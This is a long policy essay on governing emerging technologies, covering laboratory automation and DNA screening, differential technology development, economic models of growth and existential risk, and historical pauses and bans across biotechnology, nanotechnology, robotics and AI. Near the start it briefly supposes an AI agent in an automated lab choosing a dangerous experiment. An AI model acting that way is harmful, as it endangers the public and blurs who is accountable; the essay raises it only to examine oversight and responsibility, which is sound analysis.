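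Robot safety standards are of little help here because they protect staff from injury by a moving arm and don't cover the biological material it handles. The American rules on DNA orders and dangerous pathogen research apply through federal grants, so a private customer who hires a private laboratory can fall outside both. In October 2026 the US Treasury proposed a rule that explicitly names laboratory automation, but National Law Review's *Treasury Proposes to Include Biotechnology as Prohibited Technology under COINS Act* shows that it concerns American investment in foreign companies, so it would not require laboratories to refuse particular experiments.

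Responsibility can easily become unclear in such a system. The AI developer may see only a conversation, and the DNA supplier may see only a sequence. If an AI agent chooses a dangerous experiment, the customer can blame the agent, and its developer can reply that the customer set the goal. The laboratory's operator is in the best position to prevent harm, because it knows the customer, the materials and every planned step, and it can stop the robots. It would make sense to give the operator the main legal duty to check the work, while the customer remains responsible for its purpose.

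An operator may still see only part of a project. Monrad and colleagues therefore want ways to combine warning signs from different businesses and pass them to the police. Sentinel Bio has just started a programme on automated laboratories and contract research companies, but Monrad and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to design effective safeguards across the whole supply chain while keeping access easy.

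Checks might impose a lower safety tax in these laboratories than in ordinary ones, since the robots need written instructions anyway and software could examine those instructions before work begins. The rule for new benchtop synthesisers is a possible model. A laboratory robot could be built to run only experiments that an approved checking system had authorised, and to require fresh approval when an AI agent changed the plan beyond agreed limits. A fault in the checking system would then halt legitimate experiments too. The DNA policy deals with a similar problem by allowing synthesisers limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified.

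## Changing the order in which technologies arrive

Differential technology development means speeding up technologies that reduce risk relative to those that increase it, so that protection is ready when the danger arrives. For example, AI models could redesign toxins before DNA suppliers had software to recognise the results. The same models would have posed less danger if that software had come first.

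### Why order matters even if everything gets built

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the idea under the name "differential technological development" in a 2002 paper on threats to human survival. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, reprints the passage with his own objections. Bostrom thought it was probably impossible to stop a technology with large commercial potential. He also thought a single breach of a ban on self-replicating nanomachines could be fatal. But people can influence how fast each technology develops, and sometimes which comes first. He wanted defences against nanotechnology in place before many independent powers could attack with it. In biology, he wanted vaccines, drugs and sensors as early as possible and biological weapons as late as possible.

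Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) states the pessimistic premise as the technological completion conjecture. The conjecture holds that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that technology could provide, unless scientific and technological effort effectively stops. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* gives the example of a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed in the 1820s, most of which engineers had built by 1991. Such examples cannot prove the conjecture, and it cannot be refuted by pointing to a technology that nobody has built, because that technology may still be built later.

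Scientists often make a similar argument against funding cuts, saying that somebody else will do the work anyway. *Differential technological development*, a summary of the debate, quotes Bostrom's observation that they almost never use this argument against funding increases, although it would apply equally. He also points out that even if a technology is inevitable, its effects depend on when it arrives, who develops it and in what circumstances. Sandberg imagines a history in which vaccines came before long sea voyages. The Americas might then have avoided their worst epidemics.

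Nielsen thinks Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly. A ban can be worth having even if it isn't perfect, just as a lock is worth having even though it won't stop a determined burglar. For example, since 2018 the United States has pressed the Dutch company ASML, which dominates the market for advanced chip-making machines, to restrict its sales to China. Nielsen expects other companies to match those machines eventually, but perhaps not for well over a decade.

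### Advanced AI before or after advanced nanotechnology

In 2002 Bostrom wanted superintelligence, meaning an intellect far more capable than people in almost every field, to arrive before advanced nanotechnology. Superintelligence could advise governments and speed up research, which would shorten the dangerous interval between the first destructive self-replicating machines and adequate defences against them. He thought nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. His main exception was that nanotechnology should perhaps come first if copying human minds into computers was a better route to superintelligence than building AI, because nanotechnology would make the copying much easier.

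Suppose advanced AI brings a 20 percent chance of catastrophe and advanced nanotechnology a 10 percent chance. If nanotechnology comes first, people have to survive both dangers, and the total risk is 28 percent. If AI comes first and then prevents any nanotechnology disaster, the total risk is 20 percent.

In the example, however, AI should come second if rushing to get it first would raise its own risk above 28 percent. Nielsen adds that superintelligence might help attackers more than defenders. If it raised the nanotechnology risk to 15 percent instead of removing it, the total risk with AI first would be 32 percent.

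The case for developing AI before advanced biotechnology is similar, except that part of the biological danger already exists. Sandberg describes an argument that the approach to AI should be "cautious but speedy" because the transition to it is risky, but so is remaining without its protection. How long to wait then depends on the state risk from everything else. Suppose again that AI carries a 20 percent risk and would end all other dangers if it went well. If those dangers amount to 0.1 percent a year, a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the AI risk to 19 percent. If they amount to 1 percent a year, the delay would have to lower it to about 11 percent. Sandberg notes that even a superintelligence may be unable to prevent some risks, and that it may create new ones. Either possibility strengthens the case for waiting.

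Nobody chose to develop AI before molecular assemblers, but that order is nearly settled, because AI is advancing quickly and assemblers are still a proposal. In biotechnology, the order is still open to choice. AI can speed up work on both vaccines and pathogens, and governments and companies can favour the vaccines.

Opinions about the right order have changed too. Nielsen suspects that few people now think working on superintelligence reduces risk, and he wonders whether these judgements just depend on which danger gets the most attention. He still finds it plausible that people will need superintelligence to protect themselves from other technologies.

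### Safety, defensive and substitute technologies

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned Bostrom's principle into advice for research funders, regulators and companies. They recommend three kinds of risk-reducing technology, which Sandberg, one of the co-authors, explains in his own chapter:

- Safety technologies modify the risky technology itself. Better brakes on a robot arm are one example, and misuse filters on an AI model are another.
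- Defensive technologies leave the risky technology unchanged but reduce the harm it can do. A vaccine protects people whether a pathogen came from a laboratory or from nature.
- Substitute technologies provide the same benefit with less risk. Drexler's factory of fixed tools would replace nanomachines that can survive and copy themselves in the wild.

The best precedent for the strategy is clean energy. Solar panels were uncompetitive for decades, but governments and researchers kept improving them. According to Sandberg, their price has fallen by about 20 percent with each doubling of the total number shipped. Ten doublings at that rate reduce the price by 89 percent, so early support for a substitute can have a large and lasting effect. However, many protective technologies lack the market that solar panels have, since people would buy electricity anyway.

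Order also matters within a single project. In the 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with electronic locks that require a code. The armed forces resented the locks and installed them slowly. Sandberg reports that they may have set the codes to all zeros. He concludes that safety devices often fail when designers add them late.

Gan's plan for AI puts protection first by starting with safety research alone. If a company delays capability research for a year, its computing power quadruples. It can then do the capability research it had originally planned with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for more safety research. The plan would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 8 percent, even if safety research were only just productive enough for the plan to keep monthly risk under Gan's cap. Customers would lose 13 percent of the value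 of five years' service.

The plan relies on early safety research remaining useful for later, stronger models. If researchers have to study a model to learn how to control it, much of the first year's work may be wasted. Other defences built in advance have the same problem. People can stockpile masks before they know which virus is coming, but they usually can't develop a vaccine for a particular virus until they have identified it.

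### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a more optimistic version in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He called it defensive acceleration, or d/acc, in contrast to effective accelerationism, a movement that wants faster technological progress in general. Buterin favours tools that make protection easier than attack. For example, cleaner indoor air would slow the spread of any airborne disease, and software with mathematically proven security properties would be harder to hack.

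He also wants decentralised protection, because a central authority powerful enough to prevent every disaster could abuse that power. He differs here from Bostrom, who in 2002 listed surveillance among the technologies worth promoting. Nielsen expects surveillance to increase risk by default.

Defensive acceleration has an advantage over a ban because people can adopt a protective technology without waiting for everyone else to agree. But it works only where a good defence is possible. Air filters would help against a new influenza virus, but they could not protect crops and wild animals from a mirror bacterium spreading through soil. For dangers like that, preventing the technology from being developed may be the only adequate protection.

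### Hard to foresee, and hard to sell

People have often misjudged what a technology would do. Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, said it would make war impossible. In the 1960s Soviet censors let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that do not reflect radar, because they saw no military value in it. American engineers translated it and used it to develop the stealth bomber. Sandberg thinks prediction is easier when the danger lies in a technology's defining feature, as in an experiment meant to make a virus more contagious. Prediction is also easier when a technology improves gradually or spreads slowly enough for people to observe its effects.

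Even with good foresight, it can be unclear whether a technology is defensive. Nielsen's examples include the missile shield that Ronald Reagan proposed in the 1980s. It would have protected Americans from nuclear attack, but many analysts feared that a country safe from retaliation would be more willing to strike first. A vaccine can be part of a biological weapons programme if it protects the attacker's own side. Nielsen still regards vaccines as clearly protective overall, so the category of defensive technology can still be useful. He recommends that independent evaluators judge each line of work and reassess it regularly.

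Having many independent funders also helps. If ten funders each have a 10 percent chance of backing a project, the chance that at least one backs it is 65 percent. A valuable defence that most of them underestimate will therefore probably go ahead, but so will a dangerous technology that most of them rightly reject. For this reason, Sandberg considers it more reliable to speed up protective work than to hold back dangerous work.

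Markets are a further obstacle. Nielsen describes the broader task as aligning a liberal society's values and institutions, "including, crucially, the market", with differential technology development, and implies that they currently give it too little priority. A lecture on the Australian Treasury's website (May 2026) explains why markets and governments probably spend too little on preventing extinction. The benefits go to every country, so each would rather let others pay, and many of the beneficiaries have not been born. If a sensor network reduced the chance of a $10 trillion pandemic by one percentage point, it would be worth $100 billion, but no company could charge the whole world for that benefit.

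These difficulties are a reason to use the strategy selectively. Sandbrink (2024), in *Risk-sensitive innovation*, the published version of the 2022 paper, concludes that people can sometimes anticipate a technology's effects and sometimes change its timing. The strategy requires them to do both. Better screening of DNA orders meets both conditions, because it acts directly on a known danger and suppliers already have screening software that they can improve. It is much harder to predict whether a general advance in AI will reduce risk.

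### Speeding up everything at once

If people cannot reliably choose which technologies to speed up, they might consider speeding up or slowing down all of them together. The researcher Paul Christiano doubts that this matters much in the long run. In a passage quoted in *Differential technological development*, he imagines replacing the world of 1800 with that of 1900. People would have had a better century, but then the same things would have happened, 100 years sooner.

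Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that a general acceleration can improve the chance of survival. Suppose the hazard rate depends only on A, the overall level of technology, including both dangerous and protective inventions. Write δ(A) for the hazard rate at that level and v(A) for the speed at which technology passes through it. The time spent on a small step dA is dA/v(A), so cumulative risk is

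X = ∫ δ(A) / v(A) dA

and the chance of survival is e^(−X). Greater speed raises v and leaves δ unchanged, so it reduces the risk from every step. For example, suppose the world has to pass through a dangerous period that would last 50 years at the present pace, with a hazard of 0.2 percent a year, and is safe afterwards. Cumulative risk is 0.1, which means a 9.5 percent chance of catastrophe. At twice the speed, the period lasts 25 years, and the chance falls to 4.9 percent.

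Accelerating technological development would bring dangerous inventions sooner, but it would also bring safety sooner. People living through the acceleration might think it had made them less safe, because the hazard rate might rise for a while.

If the hazard rate never falls far enough, cumulative risk is infinite and catastrophe is certain. A temporary acceleration would not change that outcome, but a permanent one might make cumulative risk finite. A permanent halt at any level of technology that carries risk also makes catastrophe certain, because even a small annual risk accumulates without limit. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider a disaster that returned the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate might be lower, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the past century again.

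### When protection does not speed up too

The result depends on protection arriving faster along with everything else. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show how it can fail if protection instead improves at its own pace. Let technology grow as (1 + t)^k, where t is time and a higher k means faster progress. Let protection reduce the danger by a factor of (1 + t)^2, however fast technology advances. The hazard rate is then (1 + t)^(k−2). Adding it up over all future time gives

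X = ∫₀^∞ (1 + t)^(k−2) dt = 1/(1 − k)

as long as k is below 1.

| Growth of technology (k) | Cumulative risk | Chance of survival |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 14% |
| 0.75 | 4 | 2% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 1 or more | infinite | 0 |

In this model, faster progress is always worse. Once k reaches 1, protection improves too slowly to keep the total finite. Treaties, regulators and public understanding may follow such a timetable, since developing an invention in half the time does not halve the time needed to negotiate a treaty. Vaccine research is closer to the first model, because the same advances in biology and computing can speed up both the threat and the response.

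Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that targeted changes may be better than general ones. For example, they write that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may reduce pandemic risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research. This is Bostrom's strategy, and their result about general acceleration does not conflict with it.

### Whether richer societies buy more safety

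Faster growth may also lead people to spend more on protection. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's fuller model, society consumes a fraction x of what its technology could produce and gives up the rest for safety, through spending or through rules that forbid risky production. The hazard rate is

δ = δ₀ × A^α × x^β

where δ₀ is a constant. Risk therefore rises with technology and falls as society gives up more. If β is greater than α, society can reduce the risk by keeping consumption steady and devoting all the gains from new technology to safety.

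People in a poor society need extra consumption too badly to give up much of it for safety. As a society grows richer, further purchases add less to people's welfare, and they have more to lose in a catastrophe. Under the best policy, risk therefore rises at first and later falls. This pattern has been called an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar one that economists have proposed for pollution. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests that the sharp rise in research spending on alternative energy may be an example of this shift towards safety.

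Risk falls fast enough to allow long-term survival only if the benefit of extra consumption shrinks quickly. The parameter γ measures how quickly it shrinks. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare. Survival requires γ to be greater than 1, so that each doubling adds less than the one before.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate a world with γ at 1.5, technology growing by 2 percent a year and a present hazard of 0.1 percent a year. Risk starts to fall in about 25 years, and the chance of long-term survival is about 65 percent. Jumping ten years ahead in all technology would add 0.7 percentage points to that chance. By the same arithmetic, safety measures that halved the hazard for the next 20 years would add about 0.8 points without faster growth.

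The fall in risk is also slow. With these values, the hazard rate eventually falls by 0.4 percent a year, so it takes about 173 years to halve. Consumption grows by only 0.8 percent a year, because society gives up most of the possible growth for safety. The model therefore supports growth only when it is combined with increasingly strict regulation.

#### Thorstad's criticism

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the present is a brief dangerous period before a much safer future. People who consider today's risks high usually blame technology, and future technology will be more powerful, so they need a good reason to expect risk to fall. He considered an early draft of the growth argument one of the best reasons available, but insufficient. That draft treated consumption as the source of danger, but engineered pathogens and AI are dangerous because of what the technology can do. He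 also questioned whether spending on safety would be enough to protect society. For example, a system for deflecting asteroids could also steer one towards the Earth.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that Thorstad was criticising the earlier model and that the new one avoids the problem. Their reply is convincing on his first point, because in the new model the hazard rate rises directly with technology and can still fall under good policy. It is weaker on his second point, because the new model assumes that giving up more consumption always reduces the hazard, and the asteroid example casts doubt on that assumption.

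Thorstad also objected that real governments do not choose the best policy, partly because each country would rather others paid for it. The authors acknowledge this and say that bad policy could reduce or even reverse the benefit of faster growth, though they think the failure would have to be severe and lasting. Rivalry between countries or companies could produce such a failure, since a competitor that grows richer may spend its new wealth on trying to win.

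Even the early draft, summarised in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, made an exception for a world where larger economies greatly increase the danger and returns to research diminish rapidly.

### Transition risk and the safest speed

The discussion so far has assumed that the danger depends on the level of technology. If it comes from the act of developing something new, greater speed may not help. Suppose the hazard rate is proportional to v^ζ, where v is the speed of progress. Doubling the speed multiplies the annual hazard by 2^ζ and halves the number of years needed for the same progress, so the total hazard is multiplied by 2^(ζ−1). When ζ is 1, the total stays the same, because each experiment carries the same risk whenever it happens. When ζ is 1.5, the total rises by 41 percent, perhaps because simultaneous experiments leave inspectors with too little time for each. When ζ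 is 0.5, the total falls by 29 percent.

Faster technological development can reduce risk if policy responds well. In the paper's December 2024 version, once society has begun to give up consumption for safety, a brief acceleration reduces risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1). That limit is 5 with the values used in the simulation, where β is 2. But this result assumes that each safety measure protects against every experiment under way. Monitoring wastewater for new pathogens does this, but safety cabinets have to be bought again for each laboratory. The paper states that its model is not a thorough study of transition risk.

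In the December 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner emphasise the growth rate that minimises total risk more. They find that this rate is typically positive and "may easily be high". Below it, faster progress increases both consumption and safety. In a passage quoted in the business newsletter 2PM (*Strategy*, 2026), they explain that the safest rate can be finite if transition risk rises steeply with speed. It remains above zero, however, as long as there is any state risk.

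The safest speed can be above zero and still below the present one, so 2PM's conclusion that slowing down usually increases the danger does not follow. Suppose total risk is a/v + b × v, where v is speed relative to today's, a is the state risk at today's speed and b is the transition risk at today's speed. The safest speed is then √(a/b). If a is 0.2 and b is 0.05, the safest speed is twice today's, and moving to it would reduce total risk from 0.25 to 0.2. If the two values are reversed, the safest speed is half today's, and the reduction is the same.

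Researchers' main disagreements about AI include the balance between state risk and transition risk, so the model can't be used to decide whether AI should speed up or slow down. The warning about stagnation is also about a permanent halt to all technology. Research on vaccines and DNA screening could continue during a pause in frontier AI, so more of that protection could be ready before the next AI model arrives.

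## What the cases share and where they differ

Vaccine research can continue during a pause in frontier AI only if AI developers agree to stop and vaccine researchers can do without the frontier systems those developers would have built. The cases so far are relevant to both conditions. They differ in who paid for safety measures, what those measures slowed and what they achieved.

| Case | Safety measure | Who paid | What it slowed | Did rivals overtake? | What it achieved |
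|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–81 | Voluntary pause, then containment rules | University laboratories | Pause of 7 months to Asilomar, or 23 to the NIH guidelines | Yes, Genentech in the insulin race | Time to learn that K-12 was harmless |
| GM crops | Product approvals, import and planting bans | Developers and farmers | Ten years in Kenya; an estimated A$485 million in Australia | Countries with looser rules went ahead | No clear gain, since approved crops were no riskier than others |
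| Dangerous pathogen research | Funding pauses, then a ban | Federally funded researchers | Three years from 2014; about 16 months so far for projects suspended in 2025 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Mirror life | Scientists gave up the goal | A few research groups | Whole programmes, with no schedule to measure against | None known | Nobody has built a mirror cell, but nobody was close |
| Molecular assemblers | Voluntary design rules | Nobody | Nothing | No | Untested |
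| Nanomaterials | Safety research during development | US taxpayers | Roughly two months in five years | No sign of it | Found that long nanotubes resemble asbestos |
| Factory robots | Protective zones | Factory owners | At least 8 percent of output in two robot cells | Unknown | Injuries prevented not measured |
| Driverless cars, 2026 | Freeway pauses and a ban | Waymo and its passengers | Two to three months of freeway service | No | Kept driverless cars away from freeway road crews |
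| Frontier AI, 2026 | Pauses and withheld models | AI companies | 11 days to about four months | Anthropic lost part of its lead | Time for security work |
| Evo 2 | Some viruses left out of training | Researchers who study those viruses | Most of its ability to predict them | Unknown | Less help for anyone designing such a virus |
| DNA orders | Screening | Suppliers and customers | Orders, by an unmeasured number of days | Unscreened suppliers keep about 20 percent of orders | Repaired software caught 97 percent of the likeliest toxins in a test |

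Slow administration caused some of the longest waits. Recombinant DNA researchers took seven months to decide how to resume, but NIH took four years to exempt work with E. coli K-12 after experts had judged the strain harmless. The suspended tuberculosis projects are waiting for official guidance and a review body, not for new facts about the bacterium. AI companies decide for themselves when to resume, so their pauses have been shorter, but the people who judge whether the work is safe lose money for every week they wait.

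Developers often argue that safety measures will let a rival overtake them. The clearest example is the insulin race, which Genentech won with a method that fell outside the rules. But rules can also favour some competitors even when everyone follows them. *Learning From Emerging Technology Governance for Guiding Quantum Technology* (Marchant, Bazzi and colleagues, 2024) reports that regulatory work alone costs more than $35 million for a GM crop in the United States and can add ten years to its development. A multinational company can recover that money from a major commodity crop, but most universities, charities and small companies cannot, and few of their projects have survived.

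Nobody has measured both the cost and the benefit in any of these cases. The factory figures are for output, not injuries. Waymo's crash record suggests that its cars are safer than human drivers on city streets, but it can't show how much of that safety came from expanding slowly.

### When restraint holds

Sandberg looked at past attempts to ban or restrict technologies and found that they can work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible equipment (or its use is obvious), when few people want it, or when a single authority makes and enforces the decision. Bans tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight, when they badly want it, and when many parties are involved.

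He doesn't specify how many of these circumstances a ban needs, and some bans have held with only one. Most countries prohibit human reproductive cloning, and that ban has probably held because hardly anyone wants to do it. Many governments have wanted nuclear weapons, but making them takes materials and plants that others can monitor. President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for RAND, counts only ten that have ever had them.

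A May 2026 column in the Indian newspaper Mint attributes the restraint on mirror life to five conditions. Scientists in the field agreed that nobody could contain the harm, investors had put no money into the dangerous work, and the researchers were few enough to reach an agreement. No government was counting on a competitive advantage from being first, and the leading scientists were willing to give up projects of their own. The columnist thinks some scientists might still be pursuing mirror life if any of the five had been missing.

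The next table applies both lists to four attempts at restraint, with Sandberg's circumstances in the first three rows. The entries are judgements, and some are debatable.

| Condition | Mirror life, 2024 | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Bird flu, 2012 | AI pause letter, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, visible equipment | No | No | Partly | Yes, for training |
| Little demand | Yes | No | Yes | No |
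| One point of control | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Agreement that harm is uncontainable | Mostly | No | No | No |
| No commercial money | Yes | Almost | Almost | No |
| Small community | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| No state relying on it | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pioneers willing to stop | Mostly | Yes | Yes | A few |
| Result | Has held so far | Held until Asilomar | Held until January 2013 | Developers ignored it |

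The recombinant DNA pause held even though the scientists had not agreed that the harm would be uncontainable and many of them wanted to do the experiments. Mint's column therefore probably overstates how many conditions a pause needs, though giving up mirror life for good is a bigger sacrifice and may require more of them. All three successful attempts had a small community whose leading researchers were willing to stop.

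Even a small community can fail to restrain one member. After the gene-editing tool CRISPR appeared, scientists called in 2015 for a halt to editing human embryos that would become babies. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced that he had edited such embryos, breaking his country's rules, and he later went to prison. Vermeer reports that other researchers knew and did not stop him. The equipment was cheap and easy to hide, so this failure fits Sandberg's account. Efforts to restrain work on mirror life have the same weakness, because one success would be enough to cause harm, although building a mirror cell is far harder than editing an embryo.

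European restrictions on GM crops fit Sandberg's account too. Farmers can't easily hide a field. The early crops were cheaper or easier to grow but offered shoppers little benefit.

The 2026 ban on funding dangerous pathogen research has a single point of control, but only over federal money. In 1996 Congress similarly barred federal funding for research that creates, destroys or harms human embryos. Private funders continued to support such research, and Sandberg notes that some states paid for research to keep it from moving abroad. Dangerous pathogen research probably has fewer other funders, so the new ban may stop a larger share of it.

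#### Why AI is harder to hold back

AI met none of Mint's conditions in March 2023, when thousands of people signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause. AI companies were already worth tens of billions of dollars, and the United States and China had both made AI part of their national strategies. Vermeer writes that even many of the people who wrote or signed the letter ignored it.

Sandberg's list is slightly more encouraging for AI, because training a frontier model takes very many specialised chips. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments could restrict training far more easily than the use of existing models. They could hardly verify that a company had deleted every copy of a dangerous model, so they would have to control all the hardware that could run it.

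Control over training may not last either. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) warns that prevention becomes much harder once developers need only a few chips or can spread many chips across small sites. The proposed treaty would therefore also ban research into more efficient AI chips. If the number of chips needed for a given model halved every year, a model that takes 100,000 today would take about 100 in ten years.

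Frontier AI companies can also sell each model and use the money to build the next. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), by the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas, suggests that countries and companies have found it easier to abandon technologies that take a long time to develop and have no profitable uses along the way. Mirror bacteria and molecular assemblers fit that description fairly well.

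The pauses of 2026 happened anyway, because each company stopped only some of its own work and intended to resume. Waymo's freeway ban was also limited and reversible. Many passengers wanted the service, but the cars were easy to see and one state agency issued the permits. Both lists are therefore more useful for predicting whether a whole field will give something up than whether one developer will accept a short delay.

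### Whether safety measures slow several technologies at once

No study appears to have measured the combined effect of safety measures on nanotechnology, biotechnology, robotics and AI. For decades there was little overlap to measure, because the main pauses in biology came in the 1970s and the 2010s, and nanomaterial research never stopped. But since 2025, safety measures have interrupted pathogen projects, AI training and driverless freeway rides.

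Adding up the delays can give the wrong total. Suppose a drug project needs an AI model that arrives two months late and synthetic DNA that arrives one month late. The project loses three months if the model has to design the DNA first, but only two if the researchers can wait for both at the same time. A safety measure in one field could slow work in another in three main ways.

#### Money, researchers and officials

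The four fields seem to compete little for money. Nanomaterial safety research took less than 4 percent of the American nanotechnology budget, and AI companies use their own chips for monitoring. Few specialists could move between the fields either, for example from testing the toxicity of nanotubes to designing a robot's brakes.

Regulators' time is a more likely bottleneck. In May 2025 a single presidential order called for new policies on dangerous pathogens and on DNA screening. The White House finished the first more than ten months late and the second about 15 months late. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) must now verify DNA screening software. It has also written a voluntary framework for AI risks and has a mandate to develop standards for quantum networks.

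When one office reviews applications from two fields, extra work in one field can delay the other. Suppose the office can do 100 days of reviews a year and receives 40 one-day applications from each field. If a new safety rule doubles the review time for one field, the office needs 120 days and its backlog grows by 20 days of work a year. Applicants in the other field also wait longer, although their rules have not changed. This could explain the late policies, but so could political disagreement, and the two explanations have not been tested against each other.

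#### Rules that cover several fields

The best evidence that one rule can slow many fields comes from patent secrecy orders. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US government can keep a patent application secret if publishing it might harm national security. It has issued these orders for nuclear technology and in many other fields. Sandberg cites research finding that the orders reduced later inventions and commercial use, even after the government lifted them. But the orders protect military secrets, so their effect may differ from that of rules meant to prevent accidents.

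A safety rule can also affect work that was not its main target. Critics of gain-of-function research worried mainly about viruses that could cause a pandemic, but the 2025 suspensions stopped at least 22 tuberculosis projects. This is clear evidence of a spillover, although within biology.

A shared legal framework slows some technologies more than others. Marchant and colleagues note that the United States has governed biotechnology, nanotechnology, the internet and AI mostly through existing agencies and laws. Developers of GM crops faced heavy costs, but Congress had imposed no binding requirements on AI companies by 2024. The burden depends on how agencies apply the laws to each product.

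#### Tools that other fields use

Slowing AI could slow the fields that rely on it. Mint's columnist worries that a broad pause would hold back biology, immunology and ecology, the disciplines that revealed the danger of mirror life. In a 1955 essay quoted in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, the mathematician John von Neumann argued more generally that technologies were so intertwined that nobody could suppress only the harmful ones for long. He wrote that military secrecy lasted perhaps five years, and that a division between useful and harmful subjects would probably dissolve within ten.

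Encryption is an actual example. Until the late 1990s, the United States restricted exports of strong encryption so that it could read foreign communications, but people who were determined to get strong encryption still got it. Vermeer reports that the restrictions also slowed the use of encryption within the United States, which weakened computer security, and that American software companies lost business to foreign competitors. Some products included a weak "export-grade" option, and in 2023 researchers were still finding security flaws linked to this practice, in a radio standard used by emergency services.

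A pause in AI training should have a milder effect, because scientists keep the models they already have. A long pause would have a larger effect, because it would postpone several generations of models. The effect also depends on what governments restrict. A limit on training frontier models might not affect a specialised model such as Evo 2, but a limit on chips could affect both.

### Borrowing lessons from other technologies

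Vermeer studied nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering because people were already proposing to govern AI in similar ways. He recommends a different model for each of three possible futures:

- If AI is dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that governments can monitor, he suggests an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency.
- If the risks are small, he would let private organisations agree on standards, as they did for the internet.
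- If AI is dangerous but cheap to build, he would look to genetic engineering, where researchers developed shared norms, and he warns against copying the controls on encryption.

One AI model can belong to more than one of these futures. Training it may require thousands of chips that inspectors can count, but once somebody steals or publishes it, it is easy to copy. An agency that inspected only training would have no control over the copies.

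Vermeer's comparison also depends on what he counts as genetic engineering. He classes it as having no dual use because he describes policy at the time of Asilomar and treats biological weapons separately. But the Asilomar organisers had kept military uses off the agenda. Anyone who wants a model for governing dangerous AI needs to know how biologists dealt with misuse as well as accidents.

#### Fifteen lessons for quantum technology

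Marchant and colleagues draw fifteen lessons for quantum technology, which uses the behaviour of very small particles for computing, communication and measurement. Seven come from biotechnology, four from nanotechnology and four from AI. Some are specific enough to be useful, such as the lesson that an industry that asks for regulation may find the rules hard to remove later. American biotechnology companies lobbied for federal rules in the 1980s, partly to avoid a different set in every state. Three recent presidents have since ordered agencies to simplify those rules, with only minor results.

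Marchant and colleagues cite the American biotechnology framework both as evidence that existing laws can work well for a new technology and as a warning that costly rules can outlast their justification. Voluntary programmes have a mixed record. Every company that introduced a GM food in the United States took part in the government's voluntary safety consultation, but voluntary schemes for reporting data on nanomaterials largely failed. The food companies probably took part because they would have lost the trust of regulators and shoppers by refusing. A quantum company therefore needs to know what it would lose by refusing, which matters more than whether voluntary programmes succeed on average.

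At least one lesson rests on weak evidence. Marchant and colleagues conclude that the risks of nanotechnology were exaggerated, partly because workers who make nanomaterials have not developed mesothelioma in large numbers. But asbestos takes decades to cause mesothelioma, so it may be too early to tell.

#### Adaptive regulation

*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions*, a September 2026 paper from the George Washington University Regulatory Studies Center, starts from features that new technologies often share rather than from a particular precedent. Regulators know little at first, the technology keeps changing, extreme outcomes are possible, and people may react to a rule by evading it or campaigning against it. The paper recommends adaptive regulation as the default approach, in which regulators regularly review their rules and update them as they learn.

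The later history of recombinant DNA supports this approach, since NIH amended its guidelines about every three months once it had a procedure for doing so. A companion paper, *Evidence-First Regulation* (2026), criticizes American agencies for putting much more effort into predicting a rule's effects than into learning from them afterwards. The four-year wait to exempt K-12 shows how much harm that imbalance can do.

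Adaptive regulation is much less useful against mirror life, because the first clear evidence of harm might come after an irreversible escape. For extreme risks, the George Washington paper recommends specifying the possible disaster in advance and using scenarios to plan for it. The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria did something similar when they worked through how an infection might spread. Scenarios can help people recognize a danger before it is too late to act, but they can't show how likely it is.

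### Few cases, and mostly famous ones

Sandberg's three circumstances and Mint's five conditions for restraint allow 256 combinations of yes and no, but the first table above has only eleven historical cases. Several explanations can fit so few cases equally well. Mint's five conditions also come from one success, so some of them may have made no difference.

The same few cases also appear repeatedly. Recombinant DNA is in Vermeer's study, Mint's column, the proposed AI treaty and RAND's *Oversight of emerging science and technology*, where it is one of ten case studies. The RAND report found its cases by asking people around the world and searching online, which favours well-known cases. The resulting advice, such as that oversight should be balanced and adaptable, is so general that almost any case would support it.

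Famous cases can make restraint look more or less common than it is. Asilomar is famous because scientists agreed to restrain themselves, but Maas thinks that people generally remember failures of restraint better, because a dangerous weapon is more memorable than one that nobody built. He reports that countries abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they considered or started. He has since collected about 160 candidate cases of delay or restraint, but many still need investigation. In some, a technology may have been abandoned because it was too expensive or did not work, and we could learn little about safety from those cases.

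Sampling can reduce this bias. *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States* (Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues, 2005) compared regulation using a representative sample of 100 risks instead of well-known disputes. The broader study *The Reality of Precaution* found that Europe and the United States are each cautious about some risks and not others. Someone who looked only at GM crops would have concluded that Europe is generally more cautious.

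#### Speed, cost and secrecy

A lesson can also fail because the new technology differs in a way that matters. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. The differences these works mention most often include the speed of AI progress, the leading role of private companies and the difficulty of monitoring software.

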